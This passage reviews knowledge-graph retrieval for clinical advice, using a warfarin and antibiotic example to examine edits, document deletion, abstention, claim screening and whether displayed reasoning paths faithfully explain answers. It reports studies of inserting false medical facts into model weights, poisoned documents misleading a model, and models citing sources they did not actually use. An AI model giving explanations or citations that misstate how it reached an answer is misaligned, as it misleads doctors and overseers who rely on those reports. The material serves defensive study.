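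A looser restriction limits which entities the model may name. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) had Llama 4 Scout answer general-knowledge questions from retrieved subgraphs and blocked any answer that was not an entity in the subgraph. Even when a correct answer was available, 39 to 43 percent of the entities the model returned were wrong. This restriction keeps out invented names, but it doesn't check whether the named entity has the right relation to the question. Sulfamethoxazole is in the warfarin graph, so a model under this rule could still recommend it.

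Restricting the path controls the answer even less. In the system of Luo and colleagues, the first model could no longer write a path containing the deleted triple, but the second model, which is unconstrained, could still recommend nitrofurantoin from what it learned in training. The doctor would then see only valid paths but still receive the recommendation that the pharmacist had just withdrawn. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) uses a single model and constrains it only while it writes each triple, so the conclusion is again unconstrained.

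### Revision

A good edit changes every answer that it should and leaves the rest alone. A hospital can measure both with a fixed set of questions:

$$\text{uptake}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{q\in R}\mathbf{1}\big[a'(q)=a^*(q)\big]\qquad \text{spillover}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{q\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[a'(q)\neq a(q)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the set of questions whose correct answer changes with the edit, and $U$ is the set of all other questions. The system's answer to question $q$ is $a(q)$ before the edit and $a'(q)$ after it, and $a^*(q)$ is the new correct answer. Suppose 36 of the 40 answers in $R$ change to the new correct answer, and 24 of the 960 answers in $U$ also change. Uptake is then 90 percent and spillover is 2.5 percent, though some of the 24 may have changed by chance.

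If the system runs a query on the graph, deleting a triple takes effect the next time the query runs, and queries that don't use the triple return the same results as before. If the triples go into a prompt, the model may fill the gap with what it learned in training. The pharmacist would do better to add a triple stating that the regulator has withdrawn the indication, with the date, which the model would probably follow. For restricted decoding, Luo and colleagues suggest building the trees of permitted paths in advance to save time, but a tree built before the deletion still contains the deleted triple.

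Retraining is much less precise. Developers would have to find and rewrite the training examples that recommend nitrofurantoin for these infections, train the model again and repeat their tests, because the same weights also produce unrelated answers. The base model's original training text would still recommend the drug. Editing the weights directly is more targeted. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The same method might insert a correction, but a pharmacist couldn't read the edited weights to confirm it.

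### Deleting a document

When a language model has extracted the graph from documents, withdrawing a document means removing everything that software derived from it. Allu (2026), in *LIGHTFOOT*, reviewed the source code of 17 open-source graph retrieval systems and found only five that could delete a document. None documented or tested whether the result matched a graph that had never contained the document. Allu built a system to meet that standard:

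$$\text{delete}\big(G(A\cup B),\,B\big)=G(A)$$

$G(X)$ is the graph the system builds from a set of documents $X$. $A$ contains the documents to keep and $B$ the ones to delete. LIGHTFOOT meets the standard by recording the source passage of every extracted item and never using a model to write descriptions that merge several passages.

Allu deleted 1,140 of 11,402 documents from a graph and compared the result with a new graph built from the remaining 10,262. The two graphs were identical, including all 92,608 facts and 63,514 links between similar names. The deletion took 14 seconds and no model calls. LightRAG, which has a model rewrite the merged description of every affected entity, needed 3.7 hours and 2,187 model calls for the same deletion. Allu did not compare LightRAG's result with a rebuilt graph.

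A rival system, HippoRAG 2, also matched its rebuild on these documents, apart from rounding differences. It failed on a second collection, 160 short passages that Allu wrote about customer accounts with nearly identical names. After Allu deleted every fourth passage, HippoRAG 2's graph had 7,558 links between similar names, while a rebuild had 8,123. The counts differ because HippoRAG 2 links each entity to at most 100 similar names and doesn't replace links lost to deletion. If the limit were two, an entity whose closest matches were A, B and C would be linked to A and B. Deleting A would leave only the link to B, but a rebuild would link the entity to B and C.

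This fault loses links but does not leave deleted facts behind, so the likely harm is that a search will miss something. A drug catalog might also reach the limit, because it lists many strengths and brands of the same product. Allu did not measure how often real catalogs reach it.

Deleted facts can also remain outside the graph. LIGHTFOOT therefore clears its stored extractions, the log entries that cite a deleted document and any topic summaries that covered it. One optional component, which Allu switched off for the tests, keeps a cache that the deletion doesn't clear.

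Even exact deletion may remove less than a pharmacist expects. If a drug leaflet and a treatment guideline both recommend nitrofurantoin for the same indication, deleting the leaflet should leave that indication in the graph, because the guideline still supports it. To withdraw the indication, the pharmacist has to find every document that supports it, which is practical only if the graph records the sources of each fact.

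### Abstention

After the withdrawal, the system should decline to name an antibiotic, but tests suggest that a model often won't. Sawczyn and colleagues allowed their model to answer "unknown" and counted how often it did so when the subgraph contained a correct answer and when it didn't.

| Questions | Declined when the answer was missing | Declined when the answer was present |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 39.1% | 3.6% |
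| Complex WebQuestions | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| PUGG (in Polish) | 39.6% | 1.0% |

Llama 4 Scout rarely refused without cause, but it answered roughly half of the questions that it should have declined. The rule that every answer must be an entity in the subgraph made these failures worse, because the model can only decline or be wrong when the right entity is missing. An unrestricted model might have answered correctly from its training. On WebQuestionsSP, the subgraph lacked a correct answer for 37 of every 100 questions. The model declined about 14 of these and answered the other 23 incorrectly. Current models are well ahead of Llama 4 Scout and may decline more reliably.

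Some systems discourage the model from refusing to answer. *CoG* (2026), which has "controllable graph reasoning" in its subtitle, uses a final prompt that instructs the model to prioritize evidence from the graph, fill in missing links from its internal knowledge and avoid "refusal phrases". These instructions suit a quiz with no penalty for guessing.

In *Youtu-GraphRAG*, Dong, An and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval systems under two instructions. In "open mode" the model could use its own knowledge, and in "reject mode" it had to refuse if the retrieved evidence was insufficient. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that combine facts from several articles, their own system's accuracy fell from 86.5 percent in open mode to 81.2 percent in reject mode, while that of an older system, G-Retriever, fell from 49.0 to 6.7 percent. The same language model scored 53.7 percent without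 retrieval, so nearly all of G-Retriever's correct answers in open mode probably came from the model's own knowledge.

A hospital can run both modes to check how much the graph contributes, since a large gap shows that it is contributing little. The hospital would need separate counts, like those in the table, to find out how often the model refuses when it should.

When a query returns nothing, the system abstains, but an empty result can have several causes. *MetaboT* (2025), which describes a system for querying graphs of chemical measurements, notes that when a rewritten query fails again, either the graph lacks the data or the query is still faulty. In an early version of the agent in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, every query came back empty because the model had invented entity names.

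Software can often find out why a query returns nothing by dropping one condition at a time. If it drops the enzyme condition from the warfarin query, the query returns sulfamethoxazole, and the system can report that the only listed treatment interacts with warfarin. This is safer than presenting the loosened query's result as the answer, which is what Yuan and colleagues' system does.

The reason for a refusal is also too important to leave to a model. *PassiveQA* (2026) uses fixed rules to select the reason, such as an overly vague question or information missing from the graph, and the model only writes the wording. Nasir and colleagues keep "unknown" separate from "false". They compared 533 English health-service providers with a waiting-time target and found that 91 met it and 441 did not. The remaining provider had no usable data, so they recorded its result as unavailable rather than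 as zero. A kidney test that has not been done should likewise be recorded as unavailable.

### Screening

Screening software breaks a draft answer into claims, looks each one up in the graph and flags those that the graph contradicts or doesn't support. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, object that another language model used for this checking can hallucinate too. They also cite work by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* on how false training data can corrupt medical models.

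Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the claims and matched the medical terms to UMLS. Software then found the shortest path between the two entities in each claim and scored it by its length, how generic its entities were, and how closely its relations resembled the one in the claim. To test the scores, the researchers asked clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they had rated less than fully factual.

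The software flagged 59 percent of the claims that clinicians had marked as wrong, and 65 percent of the claims it flagged were marked ones. For every 100 marked errors, it would therefore miss 41 and flag about 32 other claims. Some of those 32 may also have been wrong, because the clinicians marked only one claim per answer. The percentages are rough because the answers came from just 16 questions. Screening was still useful for deciding which answers to withhold. When the researchers withheld the lowest-scoring answers to MedQA questions, accuracy on the rest rose more than when they withheld the answers the model was least certain about.

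The software gives no score to claims that match nothing in the graph, and this can make the warfarin test fail. Nitrofurantoin appears in only one of the seven triples. Once the pharmacist deletes that triple, the software has nothing to compare with a draft that recommends the drug. A large graph would still have other entries for the drug, but here too, adding a triple that records the withdrawal would be safer than just deleting the old one.

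Treating unmatched claims as false would cause the opposite problem. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combined a graph with a text checker, a small model that estimates how likely the retrieved passages are to support a claim. A graph built for finding new uses for old drugs covered 62.7 percent of the entity pairs in the claims, while the ontology collection BioPortal covered 94.2 percent. The checker labeled 34.2 percent of claims as contradicted with the drug graph and 25.2 percent with BioPortal.

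Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to false alarms where the smaller graph had gaps. Those gaps probably don't explain all of it, because the scoring method also differed between the two graphs and the results varied by model. Adding the smaller graph raised the share of contradicted claims from 14.6 to 27.3 percent in one model's answers but cut it from 20.7 to 10.4 percent in another's.

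Their remedy is to consult the graph only when it strongly disagrees with a confident text checker. If $p$ is the text checker's score for a claim and $s$ the graph's, the combined score is

$$P^*=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,\text{logit}(p)+(1-\beta)\,\text{logit}(s)\big) & \text{if } s<0.3 \text{ and } p>0.7\\[2pt] p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, $\sigma$ is the reverse operation and $\beta$ is the weight on the text. In their example, a draft claims that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction, so the text score is 0.93. The graph's score is 0.05, and the combination is 0.18, which implies a weight of about 0.26 on the text. The software then correctly rejects the claim. Among claims whose verdict changed when they added the graph, agreement with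 human judges rose from 63.4 to 69.8 percent.

The detector in *KG-Guard* is a small network trained to recognize wrong answers from their position in the subgraph. It reached an F1 of 82.0 on WebQuestionsSP, where flagging every answer would score 65.9. On the Polish questions it reached 84.3, but flagging every answer would score 83.5, so that result is little evidence that the detector works there. Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new detector for each combination of model and retrieval method, so a hospital would have to train another whenever it changed either one.

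Checking claims one at a time also misses harmful omissions. A draft might read, "Give sulfamethoxazole, which treats urinary tract infections." The factual claim is true and in the graph, but the draft omits the drug's dangerous interaction with warfarin. To catch the omission, the software would have to run the full warfarin query for this patient and compare the result with the recommendation. A hospital that can do that could release the query's result instead of the draft.

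### The risk from write access

A system that reliably follows corrections will follow wrong or malicious edits just as reliably. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini documents that contained false facts. The model answered 96 percent of the questions correctly without the documents and 71 percent with them. When the researchers turned the documents into a graph and told the model to use only that, it answered none correctly. Accuracy rose to 35 percent when they also let it use its own knowledge.

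GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the prompts differed in other ways, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Under the strict instruction, the model still detected an error in 63 percent of cases, although it never supplied the right answer. A hospital could therefore let a model report triples that look wrong without letting it override them.

People can also tamper with a model's weights, so doing without a graph doesn't remove the risk of tampering. Changes to a graph are easier to see, provided the hospital controls who makes them and keeps a record.

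Control starts with access rights. All users need to read the graph, but few need to change it, and whoever proposes a change should not also approve it. The same rule should apply to software. *DeepRefine* (2026) describes an agent that looks for problems in the triples it retrieves and then edits the full knowledge base. The agent in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* at least labels the extracted facts it stores as its own, so a curator can list them all and remove them together. In a hospital, such agents could submit their edits to a queue for approval.

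Review works better when the reviewer can see the source. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), experts classified the incorrect triples that language models had extracted. The source passage contradicted or did not support 58.2 percent of them, which a reviewer can check by reading the passage. Agreement between models does not replace this check. The experts found 82 errors that three extraction models had all made, and 40.2 percent of those also lacked support in the passage.

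Version records let a hospital undo a bad edit. If the system also records which version of the graph each answer used, staff can find the patients whose advice relied on the edit. Old versions also keep deleted information. This is useful when an indication is withdrawn, but it conflicts with a legal duty to erase a patient's data. Keeping patient data out of the shared graph avoids most of this conflict.

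Reviewers also need to see what an edit would do. Before they approve one, software could run a stored set of questions on the old and new versions of the graph and list every answer that changes. In a long list of edits, deleting (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) might look like routine tidying, but a reviewer would be much less likely to approve it by mistake after seeing that the system would start offering sulfamethoxazole to patients on warfarin.

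## Whether a displayed path explains the answer

A doctor who sees a path from sulfamethoxazole to bleeding next to a recommendation of nitrofurantoin will probably take the path as the reason for the recommendation. The fourth premise is that the answer did depend on the displayed path. This can be false even when the path is correct and the advice is good.

### Four properties of a path

People can mean four different things when they call a path a good explanation.

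| Property | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Path validity | Every triple in the path exists in the graph | Look up each triple |
| Support | The triples, if true, justify the answer | Compare the path with the question and the answer |
| Plausibility | The path looks reasonable to an expert | Ask experts |
| Faithfulness | The path reports what actually produced the answer | Change the triples and run the system again, or trace the computation |

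A path can have one of these properties and lack others. The triple (sulfamethoxazole, treats, urinary tract infection) is valid, but it doesn't support a claim that the drug is safe with warfarin. The seven-triple graph has no path in which sulfamethoxazole pushes warfarin off the blood proteins that carry it, but such a path would support a warning if it were true, and a pharmacist might find it plausible.

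In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

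Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because that would require already knowing how the model works, and someone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users could tell from the highlights which answers to trust, but the highlights wouldn't show what the model had used to reach them.

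In medicine, a model's explanations can score much higher for plausibility than for faithfulness. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scored the explanations of six small language models. On questions about pain management, plausibility ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 out of 1, while faithfulness ranged from 0.19 to 0.58. BioMistral, a model trained on medical text, scored 0.77 for plausibility and 0.24 for faithfulness. The faithfulness score averages three rough tests, such as whether a model reports that it can't answer when key words are missing, so the exact values mean little. Still, a hospital that compared these models by how reasonable their explanations looked would have seen little difference between them.

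Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the facts it presents as important and checking whether the answer changes, or by keeping only those facts and checking whether the answer stays the same. This applies the dependence test to what the system displays. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests on some inputs, so they recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a given task instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

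### A right answer with an invented path

In the JaMarcus Russell example from Luo and colleagues, the unconstrained model's path led to Tampa, but its answer was "Mobile, Alabama". The path is not valid, and even if it were, it would support Tampa rather than the answer given. It also can't be faithful, because a model that had followed it would have answered Tampa.

With the constraint, the path ends in Mobile, so it is valid, supports the answer and looks plausible, but there is still no sign that it is faithful. Without the constraint, the model also answered "Mobile", even though its path led somewhere else. It probably knew the birthplace from training and would have given it after almost any path.

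In another of their examples, the answer did change with the path. Asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the unconstrained model invented a path through a child to the wrong woman and named her. With the constraint, it wrote a real path through a child to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, and correctly answered with her name. This is some evidence that the answer depended on the path. The path doesn't fully support the answer, though, because two people can have a child without being married.

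Path validity is the same in both constrained examples, so it can't reveal this difference. In the complete system, it is even harder to tell whether a displayed path explains the answer, because a second model reads ten paths before it writes the final answer. Displaying any one path would leave out the other nine. Luo and colleagues also calculated their "faithful reasoning ratio" only for correct answers, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness must cover wrong answers too.

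### A valid path found after the answer

Software can also produce an answer first and then search the graph for a path to it. *MedReason* used such a search to build its training examples, and the KATY consortium plans to explain its cancer predictions after making them.

In PrimeKG, more three-triple paths start from a typical entity than there are entities in the graph, so a search for a path will often succeed whether the answer is right or wrong. Even in the small warfarin graph, whether a model recommends nitrofurantoin or sulfamethoxazole, the shortest path from the patient to the drug, ignoring the direction of the links, runs through the urinary tract infection that the drug treats. Both paths are valid and plausible, and neither includes CYP2C9.

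When language models cite documents, they can also arrive at an answer without regard to the documents and then look for one that supports it, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. The best measurements of this come from text passages, not graphs, but graph systems use the same kind of model to write their answers.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citation can be changed. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. The citation switched in this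 way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages.

These figures measure how often four copied words can move a citation. The citations that didn't move may still be unfaithful, since a model may leave a citation in place for reasons unrelated to where it got the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as those of the model they started from, and one agent did slightly worse. The study could detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

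Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They changed a value, usually a date, everywhere it occurred in the retrieved passages. If a model still gave the original value, it must have answered from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims tested came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of these claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. How often a model answered from memory depended on the size of the change. One model did so 4.6 percent of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off.

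A standard checker, which estimates whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Comparing dates would have worked in this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original date from the passages. In ordinary use, the date in the cited passage matches the date in the model's memory, so there is no mismatch to find.

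In about a quarter of the cases, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the date in the passage and the date it had learned in training, and noted that the source seemed wrong. A doctor would learn more from seeing that disagreement than from seeing only a citation.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation of why citations come apart from answers. They copied internal states of Llama 3.1 8B between two runs, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant document, to find which states controlled the decision to cite. When the document contained "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seemed to be registering that the same name appeared in both places. Its internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The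 decision to cite may therefore run alongside the production of the answer. If models treat triples in the same way, a triple that mentions warfarin could attract a citation simply because the question also mentions warfarin. The study covers one small model and simple factual questions.

### Two independent paths to one answer

Removal tests that delete one triple at a time can miss evidence the answer depends on when other evidence in the graph is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the warfarin graph also contains a direct triple, (sulfamethoxazole, interacts with, warfarin), and the system warns against a drug if it finds either this triple or the path through CYP2C9. The warning remains if only the direct triple or only the triple on CYP2C9 is deleted, but disappears if both are.

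Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume that each part of the input contributes independently, though they do not endorse the assumption. It fails when two paths lead to the same answer. A display of one path is then accurate but incomplete, and a pharmacist who deletes a triple on that path will still see the warning because the other path supports it.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, propose a method with this weakness. Their software removes one entity or relation at a time from the retrieved subgraph, has the model answer again and scores the importance of the removed component $p$ as

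$$\text{Imp}(p)=1-\text{sim}(a_0,a_p)$$

where $a_0$ is the original answer, $a_p$ is the answer without $p$, and sim measures how similar the two are in meaning. In the warfarin example, the direct triple and the triple on CYP2C9 would both score close to zero. The software then divides all the scores by the highest one, so that the top component gets a 1. If the model ignored the graph entirely and the answers differed only by chance, some component would still get a 1.

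The evaluation of XGRAG has a different problem. XGRAG beat an earlier text-based method by 14.81 percent, but the researchers counted a component as important if it resembled the answer. For the answer "They set off to wash clothes", an entity called "Clothes" counted as correct evidence. This comes closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. If the answer were "nitrofurantoin", the triple (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) would probably not count as evidence, even though the answer depends on it.

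### Provenance as algebra

Database researchers have a more exact way to record how facts lead to a result. They give each triple a symbol, multiply the symbols of triples that must be combined to reach the result, and add the products for alternative ways of reaching it. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) applies this method to graphs that a language model has extracted from text. The model also translates each question into a SPARQL query, and the database then computes the answer together with its algebraic expression.

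In the warfarin example, four triples matter for the warning:

- $p$: (the patient, takes, warfarin)
- $i$: (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9)
- $b$: (CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin)
- $d$: (sulfamethoxazole, interacts with, warfarin)

A query asks which drugs interact with something the patient takes, either directly or through an enzyme. It returns sulfamethoxazole with the expression

$$p\cdot i\cdot b+p\cdot d$$

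A pharmacist can predict the effect of an edit by entering 1 for each remaining triple and 0 for each deleted one. The warning stands if the total is above zero.

| Deleted triples | Value | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1+1=2$ | Yes |
| $i$ | $0+1=1$ | Yes |
| $d$ | $1+0=1$ | Yes |
| $i$ and $d$ | $0+0=0$ | No |
| $p$ | $0+0=0$ | No |

The expression shows both paths and why removing only one changes nothing. It also represents facts with several sources, because GraphRAGProv gives each extraction its own symbol, linked to the exact words in the source. For example, if a leaflet and a guideline both support an indication, the indication appears as a sum of two symbols.

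Multiplication and addition can't express an exclusion. The earlier warfarin query returned nitrofurantoin because it treats the infection and no enzyme interaction ruled it out. With only these two operations, the expression for that answer is the single triple (nitrofurantoin, treats, urinary tract infection), which doesn't show why the other antibiotic was rejected. A complete display would also need the interaction query.

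When the query produces the answer, the expression is a faithful explanation because it records the computation that the database carried out. El Amrani and Galárraga tested 400 general-knowledge questions and could trace 311 answers back to the source text. All 311 matched the answers from running the query normally. The success rate would probably be lower on new questions, because the model that built the graphs and wrote the queries had access to the expected answers, and the researchers supplied the right passages.

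These faithful traces showed that some correct answers rested on bad reasoning. Asked which country a film's director came from, the system correctly answered India, but it had relied on the word "Indian", which described the film rather than the director. Asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, it gave the right year, 1986, although the query never checked which company had published the game. The source text backed both triples in the *Labyrinth* trace, but the triples did not support the answer. A reader could find the mistake because the trace showed what the query had done.

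When a query returns nothing, there is no trace to inspect. One query for the birth date of a person's father failed because the graph held the father under two identifiers, with the family relation attached to one and the birth date to the other. The researchers had to examine the graph and the query to find the cause.

The guarantee no longer holds if a language model writes the final answer. The expression $p\cdot i\cdot b+p\cdot d$ then describes two paths that were available to the model. The model might have used either, both or neither, and the display would look the same in every case. El Amrani and Galárraga argue that in graph retrieval generally, a retrieved path may show the available evidence without specifying how the answer came about. If a system displayed the labels behind Liu and colleagues' Knowledge Grounded Rate next to its answers, a doctor would know which answers came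 straight from a graph query and so have an exact trace.

### What an exploring agent leaves out

An agent that explores a graph typically visits many more entities than it cites. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested an agent on general-knowledge questions that combine several facts. It visited about twelve entities per question and cited about two. The researchers then changed the graph for each question and ran the agent again.

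They also tested an evidence-first version of the agent, which had to submit its citations and have them validated before it could answer. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25. The researchers had started with 30 questions but dropped five that the model could answer without a graph.

| Graph available on the new run | Ordinary agent | Evidence-first agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (original run) | 19 (76%) | 20 (80%) |
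| Cited entities removed | 9 (36%) | 8 (32%) |
| Same number of random entities removed | 21 (84%) | 19 (76%) |
| Only the cited entities kept | 17 (68%) | 7 (28%) |
| All entities kept, but source text only for cited ones | 18 (72%) | 15 (60%) |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 (68%) | 17 (68%) |

The cited entities clearly affected the ordinary agent's answers. It answered ten fewer questions correctly when they were removed, but no fewer when random entities were removed. The evidence that the uncited entities also influenced its answers is weak. Removing them lowered accuracy from 76 to 68 percent, but with 25 questions that is a difference of only two answers, the same size as the apparent gain from removing random entities.

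The cited entities were often not enough on their own, most clearly for the evidence-first agent, which fell from 20 correct answers to 7. This may be partly because the agent could no longer navigate the graph. For example, if an answer cites sulfamethoxazole and warfarin, keeping only those two removes CYP2C9, which connects them. Consistent with this explanation, the agent recovered to 15 correct answers when the researchers restored the other entities without their source text.

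It may also explain an apparent conflict with Canedo, who found that the triples around the answer path made almost no difference. Canedo put the path directly into the prompt, so the model didn't have to search for it. An agent that explores the graph needs the surrounding entities to reach the evidence, even if its answer doesn't depend on them.

A reader who sees only a model's citations can also miss how much irrelevant material the model was given. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) studied requirements for aviation software, where certification depends on tracing each requirement through a chain of links to others. Its graph system gave the model about 15 requirements per question, of which 12 percent were relevant. The answers cited about five, of which 48 percent were relevant.

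Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, then assessed whether the retrieved requirements supported each answer. The paper calls this faithfulness, but it is closer to support as defined here. The judges accepted 74 and 78 percent of the graph system's answers to questions that needed one link, but only 40 and 33 percent when questions needed three or more. Akarsu and colleagues suggest that following links brought in requirements from other parts of the software that contradicted the question. There was no comparable drop on Wikipedia questions, where linked passages tend to stay on topic.

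A medical graph could resemble the aviation one, since the neighbors of CYP2C9 include both drugs that slow the enzyme down and drugs that speed it up. But the evidence for the decline is weak. GPT-5.4 generated the requirements, answered the questions and judged the answers. When the same judges reassessed the same answers eleven weeks later, their verdicts matched the earlier ones only about half the time. On a new batch of answers, GPT-5.4's verdicts again showed a decline, but GPT-4.1 accepted almost everything, so its verdicts showed none.

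### Evidence before the answer

One possible remedy for post-rationalization is to require the evidence before the answer, as the evidence-first agent does. It gave one more correct answer than the ordinary agent, which could be due to chance. Its citations were no more complete than the ordinary agent's, since it did far worse when it had only the evidence it had cited. Jeripity Venkata found that models follow a supplied fact less often once they have committed to an answer, which is a separate reason to ask for the evidence first.

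But a model may arrive at its answer before it writes the path that appears to lead there. If it has already learned that warfarin and sulfamethoxazole interact, it can select the path through CYP2C9 because that path fits the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) likewise argues that the reasoning a model writes before answering may present a valid route to the answer without describing the computation that produced it.

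*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help predict how the models will behave. Longer reasoning made little difference to this benefit, with a small positive trend for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2. A path that a model writes may therefore help predict its behavior on similar cases, but longer reasoning is unlikely to make the path a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

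### Rewarding agents for finding the evidence

Sometimes the display lacks the evidence because the agent never retrieved it. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent called PoG on GTSQA, a set of questions with known supporting triples. PoG answered 39.3 percent of the questions correctly, but its graph results contained the correct answer for only 35.7 percent of the questions. At least 9 percent of its correct answers must have come from somewhere else, presumably the model's own knowledge.

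Developers usually reward agents for correct answers, so an agent can earn the reward without using the evidence. Sun and colleagues changed the reward, which required training questions with known evidence, so they built the questions backwards from the graph. In the warfarin graph, for example, a developer could start with the question "Which antibiotic inhibits CYP2C9?" and replace the enzyme's name with "the enzyme that breaks down warfarin". Answering the new question requires two triples, both of which the developer already knows.

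During training, the agent earns a reward in proportion to its evidence coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|T\cap S|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of supporting triples and $T$ is the set of triples that the agent retrieved. If the agent finds that sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9 but never retrieves the triple linking the enzyme to warfarin, its coverage is one half. Each triple counts only once. When the researchers rewarded repeats, the share of queries that retrieved a supporting triple the agent already had rose from 8.6 to 29.4 percent.

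The resulting agent, FoG, reached 58.6 percent coverage on GTSQA, compared with 54.1 percent for the best earlier agent. It answered 50.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 47.7 percent. Without the new reward, its coverage was 51.4 percent. The method improved coverage, but the trained agent still missed about two-fifths of the supporting triples. Coverage also measures only retrieval, so an agent could retrieve both triples on CYP2C9, receive the full reward and then answer from memory.

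### Recording the whole search

Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that provenance should cover an agent's entire search, including the entities it visited but didn't cite. Ordinary software can keep this record by logging every query, every result and their order. Because the model doesn't write the log, it can't edit the log afterwards.

Such a log would be far too long for a doctor to read during a consultation, since a single step from CYP2C9 in a real graph can return many drugs. A hospital could display a short path and keep the full log for pharmacists and investigators, who could check it if a patient bled after taking sulfamethoxazole with warfarin. If the agent had never retrieved the triple on CYP2C9, the fault would lie in the graph or the search. If it had, the log alone couldn't show whether the model had used the triple, so they would have to run the question again with the triple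 removed or replaced.

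## What clinical settings require of an explanation

An explanation can report exactly what produced an answer and still be useless to a doctor who can't understand it or has no time to read it. Three groups of researchers have therefore drawn up broader criteria for explanations in medicine, and regulators in the United States and the European Union have added legal requirements. The researchers wrote their criteria mostly for scans and tables of patient data, so anyone judging a path from a knowledge graph has to adapt them.

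### Three sets of criteria

In *Guidelines and evaluation of clinical explainable AI in medical image analysis* (2023), Jin, Li, Fatehi and Hamarneh propose five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians can understand the explanation without technical training |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation fits the way clinicians reason about the decision |
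| Truthfulness | The explanation reflects how the model reached its output |
| Informative plausibility | A clinician's sense of how plausible the explanation is helps them tell whether the output is right |
| Computational efficiency | The explanation arrives within the time a clinician can wait |

Jin and colleagues tested 16 techniques for making heatmaps, colored overlays meant to mark the parts of a scan that mattered most to the model. The techniques failed on truthfulness (another name for faithfulness) and informative plausibility, so the researchers judged them inadequate for clinical use.

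Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer a longer list, with 14 items in four groups, for people who develop, report on or review explainable AI (XAI). They call it provisional and plan a wider consensus process.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Purpose of the explanation |
| Clinical attributes | 2. Domain relevance; 3. Reasonableness, also called coherence; 4. Actionability |
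| Decision attributes | 5. Correctness; 6. Confidence; 7. Consistency; 8. Robustness; 9. Causal validity |
| Model attributes | 10. Narrative reasoning; 11. Bias and fairness; 12. Model troubleshooting; 13. Interpretation; 14. Limitations |

Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes on four-point scales. Brankovic and colleagues recommend asking several experts, and they warn that a total across the three scales means little. They give length of stay as an example of poor actionability, because a long stay predicts that a patient will get worse but a doctor can't do anything about it. The path from sulfamethoxazole to bleeding is more actionable, because the doctor can choose another antibiotic.

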